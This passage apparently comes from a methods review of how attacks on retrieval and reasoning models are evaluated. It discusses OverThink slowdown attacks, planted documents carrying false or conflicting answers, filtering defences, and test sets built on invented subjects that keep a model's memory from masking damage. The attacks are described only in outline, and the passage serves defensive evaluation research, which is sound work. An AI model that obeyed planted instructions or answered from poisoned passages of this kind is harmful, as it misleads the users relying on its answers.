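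However, the table has no result for the tailored attack without a defence. The attack itself may have lowered accuracy before the filter was applied. The table also has no result for a filtered clean story, which would show how much the filter lowers accuracy without an attack. The 30% result is below the 50% expected from guessing. With ten questions, that could be chance, or the model may sometimes have declined to name a murderer because the shortened story contained too little evidence. Such a reply would still score 1 for contextual correctness.

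Paraphrasing may also have removed clues from the stories. A paraphrase should be about as long as the original, but under the general attack GPT-4o reduced the altered stories from about 1,520 tokens to 348, so it was summarising them. Accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. On FreshQA, paraphrasing had shortened the articles even more, but o1 still answered all five questions correctly.

### Other differences between FreshQA and MuSR

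Even if the filtering figures were reliable, the contrast between FreshQA and MuSR would not show how much stored knowledge contributed. A filter would probably reduce accuracy more on MuSR even if a model knew none of the answers in either dataset, because the relevant facts are spread through the story, while one sentence of a FreshQA article may be enough to answer the question.

Suppose a filter keeps each necessary fact 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then keeps the fact needed for a one-fact question in 90% of cases, but keeps all the facts needed for a ten-fact mystery in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of cases. These numbers are invented, and a reader can sometimes solve a mystery with a clue missing, but the example shows that a large gap between the two kinds of question can appear even when memorized answers play no part.

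Filtering is also easier on FreshQA. If the question is how many members the United Nations has, a sentence that gives the number is obviously relevant. In a murder mystery, a detail such as when someone waters the seedlings may seem irrelevant until the reader has worked out how the victim died, so a filter may remove it.

The FreshQA inputs in the filtering test were also almost seven times as long as the MuSR inputs, so there was more irrelevant material to remove. Long articles may repeat the answer, which gives the filter several chances to keep it, while a MuSR story is more likely to mention a clue only once.

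The answer format biases the comparison in the opposite direction. MuSR questions come with a short list of options, so a model can guess correctly without the story, whereas FreshQA's free-form answers are much harder to guess without some relevant knowledge. Guessing would therefore make a destructive filter look less harmful on MuSR than on an equally unfamiliar FreshQA question.

Finally, the questions differ in difficulty. o1 answered all five FreshQA questions correctly with the original articles, while the model in the MuSR test started at 60% accuracy. A model that can barely solve a mystery may fail when the filter changes the story slightly, but an easy question may still be answerable from poorer text. The two tests may also have used different models.

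Researchers could tell some of these explanations apart without a new dataset. If o1 answered the five FreshQA questions correctly with no article, its score after filtering couldn't be used to judge the filter. If it failed without the articles but succeeded with the filtered text, the filter must have kept something useful. Reading the filtered murder mysteries would show whether they still contained clues that the model failed to use.

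### Datasets in later slowdown tests

The 2026 additions to OverThink again use questions that the model can answer without the context, a problem that MuSR was meant to avoid. In a small test with pictures, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-5 what they should know about a cat or an apple, and it could have answered both questions without any picture. Altering the picture doubled the amount of reasoning for the cat and nearly tripled it for the apple. The answer about the cat also changed, from advice on care to facts such as the number of bones, although both answers were harmless and relevant.

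A later revision adds 180 tests of coding agents, half of them with altered files. The tasks are mainly to write Python programs, such as a blackjack game. A capable model can write one without reading the accompanying instructions, so a working game is weak evidence that it used them. A better test would require something that appears only in the files, such as an unusual house rule.

Zhu and colleagues used mathematics and programming problems that state everything the model needs in the question. Their tests therefore can't show whether a model still uses a supplied passage, but they show that the OverThink attack can make models answer incorrectly. On BigCodeBench-Complete, the attack reduced the accuracy of two open models, QwQ-32B from 63.3% to 15.3% and Qwen3-32B from 64.7% to 22.0%. Zhu and colleagues attribute these drops to the unrelated instructions derailing the models. One would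 not have predicted the drops from the near-perfect SQuAD results of other models.

Zhang and colleagues tested questions that come with documents, using 200 numerical questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Both sets draw on Wikipedia, so models may already know some of the facts. The instructions also told the models to check their answers against their own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues don't report closed-book accuracy, so readers can't tell how many answers came from memory.

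In all ten combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 9 to 34 points higher under attack than without it. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MuSiQue, for example, rose from 35% to 69%. Longer reasoning may have helped, but each planted document also gives several conflicting numbers, one of which appears to be the correct answer. The attack may therefore have supplied answers that the models could not recall or find in the genuine documents.

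Results from a defence based on TrustRAG, which filters suspicious documents, fit this explanation. On HotpotQA, the defence reduced R1's slowdown from 20.8× to 5.3×, while accuracy fell from 75% to 64%, still above the 50% measured without any attack. For all five models, accuracy after filtering was between the no-attack and undefended-attack levels. If the planted documents did contain the answers, the filter lowered accuracy partly by removing those documents, and someone who compared only the attacked and defended scores would mistake this for damage to the genuine evidence.

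## Tests that vary only whether the answer is already known, 2024 to 2026

The OverThink results for FreshQA and MuSR are hard to compare because the datasets differ in much more than whether a model knows the answers. A cleaner test would vary only whether the model knows them. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) took a step towards such a test in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* by writing passages about things that do not exist. If a passage describes Zorg as a stew and the question is what Zorg is, a model has no stored answer that it could recall or that the passage could contradict.

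They argued that tests that use real subjects give misleading results. If the passage agrees with what the model knows, the model may answer correctly even if it failed to read the passage. If the passage contradicts what the model knows, as in entity substitution, the model may understand the text but still answer wrongly because of the conflict.

### One fact in three versions

Basmov and colleagues started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly without help, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. In the supported version, the passage was ChatGPT's own answer, women's rights. The contradicting version changed the answer to immigrants' rights. The imaginary version kept women's rights but replaced Wollstonecraft with "the Zogloxians" in both the passage and the question.

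The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Every model scored at or near 100 F1 on the supported version and only slightly lower on the imaginary one. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5 scored below 70, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 with the other prompt were almost unaffected. About 93% of the errors on these plain statements were refusals to answer and few were remembered answers, so a study that counted only remembered answers would have missed most of the effect.

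All the models could read a single plain sentence, so there were few reading errors that a memorized answer could have hidden. Basmov and colleagues then reworded the passages so they no longer stated the fact. One new version said that the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. The correct response is that the text does not answer the question, but models often replied "women's rights" as if the condition were absent.

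With these hypothetical passages, the models made this mistake more often when the answer matched their memory. When it contradicted their memory, most of them declined more often and so scored higher. Contradictions therefore lowered scores on answerable questions but raised them on unanswerable ones. The results of an attack study that relies on contradictory passages could be too high or too low, depending on how many of its questions are unanswerable.

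Each version had only 50 questions, and the passages were far shorter than a web page. Researchers later built larger tests on the same principle.

### Newly written documents

For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid a data company to produce 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each. The company's 80 to 90 writers invented news stories, company policies and local histories about imaginary people and places. Other workers wrote five questions per document after reading only a summary, so about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document.

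The researchers compared the results with those for TriviaQA, whose documents describe the real world. The table shows recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's reply.

| GPT-4o recall (%) | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| RepLiQA | 8.6 | 60.9 |

If a filter deleted every document and GPT-4o answered from memory, its TriviaQA score would rise by six points, but its RepLiQA score would fall sharply, from 60.9% with documents to 8.6% without them. The exact size of the RepLiQA drop is uncertain because the 8.6% excludes unanswerable questions and the 60.9% appears to include them.

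The 26-point gap between the two datasets in the last column does not measure the value of memory, because RepLiQA also has different documents, longer answers and questions that the model should decline. RepLiQA's five parts share the same writing process, but it has no matching set of questions about real facts.

Models can answer some questions without the document even when the document is invented. One RepLiQA question asks what the Banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore, and a model can answer "death" from real folklore. Another asks what an invented Dr. Moreno said about lack of sleep, and GPT-3.5 correctly guessed, without the document, that it raises the risk of depression and anxiety. GPT-3.5's recall without documents was 34.7%, partly because its long replies shared many words with the reference answers. An attack study using RepLiQA would still need a run without context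 to find the questions a model can answer without the document.

Some of the documents probably came from a language model. Monteiro and colleagues found 25 that end with a note saying, in effect, that the user had asked for no conclusion, and about 130 with unfilled placeholders such as "[Region]". A model may guess the contents of such documents more easily than the contents of documents a person made up.

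### Generated fictional worlds

Inventing the facts with software takes less work than having people do it. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a new population of characters for each evaluation, with family trees, friendships, dates of birth, jobs and hobbies. Fixed templates turn these facts into a short article about each character. A grammar produces questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?", and a logic program works out every correct answer from the facts.

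This lets researchers change the number of articles while keeping the question types the same. The table shows GPT-4o's average F1 score on 500 questions per world.

| GPT-4o, F1 | 50 characters | 500 characters | 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles in the context | 50.7 | 41.0 | Too long |
| Four articles from one search | 20.5 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Repeated searches | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |

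The single search does badly because David's article gives his friend's name but not the name of the friend's nephew, which the model cannot recall from memory, so the system needs to search again. The prompts for the first and third rows also included worked examples, but adding examples to the single search lowered its scores further.

A researcher studying attacks could use the logic program to work out which articles each question needs, then check whether a filter kept them. Running the same attack on several worlds would show whether the result depends on one set of characters. The questions would have to be fairly easy, because an attack can't lower a system's score much if it scores only 10 on clean text. Gong and colleagues report near-perfect scores on questions with few reasoning steps when models had all the articles or could search repeatedly.

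The templates produce very plain prose, such as one sentence giving David's job and another giving his hobby. An attacker's ordinary paragraph would stand out more here than on a web page, so these tests might overstate how well a filter works. Some answers are also easy to guess, such as how many brothers someone has. The published results do not include a run without the articles, which would show how much such guesses contribute to the scores.

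### The same questions with real and invented names

RepLiQA and PhantomWiki show how models perform without stored answers, but not how much better they would perform with them. Measuring that difference requires the same question in a familiar and an unfamiliar form. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) creates such pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One version of a document is about Geoffrey Hinton and Toronto, and the other uses the invented names "Caleb Ardent" and "Metrovale" but keeps the same sentences and links between facts.

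Their software keeps related names consistent, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. It moves every date by 39 years, which preserves the order of events. It also leaves out figures such as the heights of mountains, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest even under an invented name. A language model writes the invented version of each document first, which makes it less likely to add real facts from memory. The software then restores the real names.

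The result is more than 6,000 documents and 1,200 questions in each version. Each question requires facts from several documents.

| GPT-5 mini, F1 | Real names | Invented names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Needed documents, among ten supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Documents from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Documents from repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |

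The second row suggests that the invented names did not make the text harder to read. Three other models scored 5 to 10 points higher with the invented names. Gu and colleagues think stored knowledge about the real names may have interfered with these models' answers.

The study includes no attack, but a poor search damages the context much as a bad filter does. When GPT-5 mini had to rely on one search instead of receiving the needed documents, its score fell by 38 points with real names and 66 with invented ones. A researcher who used only real names would have recorded little more than half the loss found with invented ones.

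Part of the 27-point difference comes from better search results rather than from GPT-5 mini filling gaps from memory. The search found 56% of the needed documents in the real version and 45% in the invented one. It used a language model to index the documents, and Gu and colleagues suggest that such systems may work less well on unfamiliar material.

The closed-book score also captures only part of how memory helps. If GPT-5 mini had been protected only on the questions it could answer without documents, about 22% of the total, the loss with real names should have been around 52 points instead of the observed 38. The better search explains some of the difference, and partial knowledge may explain more. For example, a model asked whom Ryan Reynolds's birthplace is named after may already know that he was born in Vancouver and need a document only for the origin of the city's name.

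Renaming needs checking because it can change more than how familiar a question is. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered a question with "United Kingdom". When a placeholder replaced "Europe" in the question, the model answered with a made-up placeholder for a country. In another case, the anonymization software removed all but one of the answer options, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right.

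A description can also identify someone whose name is missing, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge about their own anonymised training text. To reduce this risk, Gu and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that each page described something real under a false name and asked it to guess the real subject. They removed every page whose subject it identified, but a stronger model might recognise some of the remaining ones.

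### Whether the tests stay unfamiliar

Once researchers publish a test, its invented facts can enter training data. Developers try to filter them out, but their methods miss some. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for training documents that share at least eight consecutive tokens with a benchmark question. This search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, and the developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks whose results they report. Developers who filter this way would probably not check for an obscure attack benchmark.

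Monteiro and colleagues tried to delay the problem by releasing RepLiQA in parts. They published the first in June 2024 and scheduled the other four for December 2024 to June 2025. They also defined a leakage gap:

leakage gap = score on the first part − score on the latest part.

All five parts are alike, so a model trained on none of them should have a gap near zero. A clearly positive gap suggests that the model was trained on the first part but not the latest. A gap near zero is ambiguous for a model trained in 2026, because its training data may have included all five parts.

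PhantomWiki generates a new world whenever someone needs one, rather than relying on fixed releases. Even 50 characters have 1,225 possible friendships, so two worlds are very unlikely to be the same. Gong and colleagues left testing whether this prevents leakage in practice for future work. Training on old worlds couldn't reveal who David's friend is in a new one, but it could teach a model to answer the question templates, much as practice on MuSR improved scores on unseen stories.

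The published SynthWorlds documents can leak too. The original set cost $372 in model fees, so researchers can afford to make another with different names. They can also detect a leak fairly easily, because memorised answers would raise the closed-book score for the invented version well above 0.2.

Removing benchmark questions from the training data does not prevent a model from learning the answers to questions about real facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that a model may learn all the facts a benchmark requires from ordinary training text, even if no benchmark question leaked. A model trained without any copy of TriviaQA would still know most of the answers.

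### Screening out questions the model can answer alone

Closed-book screening works with existing questions. Researchers ask each question without its context and either discard those the model answers correctly or report them separately. *SagaScale* (2026), a test based on full-length novels, discards a question if any of several models answers it without the book. This screening reduced k, the share of known questions, without any change to the novels, and the highest closed-book accuracy afterwards was 11.7%.

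The rule for discarding questions matters a great deal when the answers are multiple-choice. If three models guess independently among four options on a question none of them knows, at least one will be right 58% of the time, at least two 16% of the time and all three less than 2% of the time. Discarding every question that any model answers correctly would therefore remove many good questions, while discarding only those that all three answer correctly would keep some that one or two models know.

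Eltahir and colleagues discarded questions that at least two of three models answered correctly without the passage. This removed 49.7% of the 3,972 questions in QuALITY, far more than guessing would explain. But Qwen3-8B, which they had not used for screening, answered 33% of the remaining questions correctly without the passage, compared with 25% for random guessing. The three screening models would do badly on the remaining questions almost by definition, so Eltahir and colleagues left those models out of their QuALITY results.

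A single closed-book attempt can also miss facts that a model knows, because the model may recall a name under one wording of the question but not another. A damaged passage may also contain a hint that helps the model remember, as the swapped passages in *DisentQA* seemed to. Asking each question in several wordings would find more of what the model knows but also produce more lucky guesses, so a researcher might count a question as known only if the model usually gets it right.

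A low closed-book score does not prove that a model lacks the facts. In *SpecRead* (2026), a test about hardware specifications, a small model correctly answered 36.7% of 60 questions with the text and 5.0% without it. But some of the questions asked the model to find a contradiction planted in the text, which is impossible without the text. *SpecRead* therefore draws no conclusion from those questions about what the model had memorised.

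Screening also ties the test to a particular model. *StudyBench* (2026) selected textbook and Olympiad problems that Qwen3-8B almost always failed in eight attempts, then used the same problems to test Claude Opus 4.7, although the screening shows little about what Opus 4.7 knows. Screening separately for each model avoids this but gives each model different questions. A model that knows a lot would be tested only on obscure ones, so its accuracy under attack could look worse than that of a model that knows little.

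Keeping only questions that no model can answer gives every model the same set, but those questions may be unusually hard. *StudyBench* removes any problem Qwen3-8B can reliably solve, whether it memorised the solution or worked it out. In reading tests, questions about rare names may have fewer helpful passages and less familiar wording. If an attack lowers scores more on unknown questions, their difficulty could therefore be the reason.

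Reporting known and unknown questions separately is usually better than discarding the known ones. The separate figures still can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the two groups contain different questions. Changing the names in a question removes this difference by giving each question a version the model knows and one it doesn't.

### Crossing familiar and invented names with an attack

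The following example uses invented numbers and combines paired questions with a closed-book run. A researcher takes 100 questions about real subjects and makes a renamed copy of each question and its passage. Each model answers both versions with no context, with the clean passage, and with the attacked passage. Model A answers from memory when it can't get the answer from the passage. Model B follows an instruction to answer only from the passage, except in the no-context run, where the researcher asks it to use its own knowledge.

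| Invented accuracy (%) | No context | Clean passage | Attacked passage | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, real names | 70 | 92 | 80 | 12 |
| Model A, renamed | 2 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Model B, real names | 70 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Model B, renamed | 2 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

Damage is the clean score minus the attacked score. The amount that stored knowledge masks is

masked damage = damage with renamed subjects − damage with real subjects.

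For Model A this is 40 − 12 = 28 points, so memory hides 70% of the damage. For Model B it is 40 − 38 = 2 points, or 5%. The two models have the same closed-book score and lose the same amount on the renamed questions, so neither figure shows the difference between them. Model A's hidden share equals k because the model kept every answer it knew. Model B knew as many answers but hardly used them, like the Llama model in Fasolino's test with irrelevant passages.

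The other columns help check the design. If the model had scored 30% on the renamed questions with no context, it could still guess the answers or recognise the subjects. If the clean renamed score had been 70%, the new names might have made the text harder to understand. With 100 questions, the estimate of 28 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so a real study would need several hundred questions.

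The attack must also be equally strong in both versions. Fasolino's software altered passages using a fixed list of names, so it would change nothing in a text about Metrovale. Even on real text, when set to change a number in all three passages, it did so only 6% of the time. Researchers should therefore record what the attack actually changed. If the attacker plants "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the renamed version should use Sydney's new name, since a real city in an imaginary country might make the model more likely to reject the planted answer.

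When an attack plants a falsehood, the model's prior knowledge can mask the damage in two ways. The model may recall the right answer after losing the useful text, or it may reject the false claim because it contradicts what the model knows. Adding a condition that deletes the passage without planting anything would help separate these two effects. To test a slowdown attack, the researcher would insert the same unrelated problem in both versions and record reasoning tokens as well as accuracy.

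### The case for keeping familiar facts

A good argument against judging attacks only on invented subjects, such as Metrovale, is that people ask real systems about real ones, such as Canberra. If a model answers correctly because it remembers the answer, the user is safe from that attack, and a test that removes the memory will exaggerate the danger. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains models to do this, drawing on stored knowledge when the context is misleading and remaining accurate when the context is correct.

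This argument is right about risk in use. If Model A's users ask the same mix of questions as the real-name test, they will lose 12 correct answers per 100 questions, not the 40 lost on renamed questions. But the 12-point loss does not measure context dependence, the degree to which a correct answer requires the supplied text. It also doesn't show how much of the passage's value the attack destroyed.

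The 12-point figure also applies only to that mix of questions. If people used Model A to search a company's private documents, whose contents it could not have learned in training, the attack would lower its score by about 40 points.

Knowing the answer also does not reliably protect a model. In the RAGStress benchmark by Yang and colleagues, documents that stated false answers reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 27%, well below its score with no documents. In Fasolino's test, the model could answer most of the questions from memory, but it lost 72% of the answers it had got right with clean text when the software succeeded in altering all three passages. The model had been instructed to use only the passages, and Fasolino warns that results could differ for facts outside its training data.

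A model that resists attacks by relying on its memory may also reject true updates when that memory is out of date. Tests of risk in real use should therefore include true updates as well as attacks, in roughly the proportions that users will encounter.
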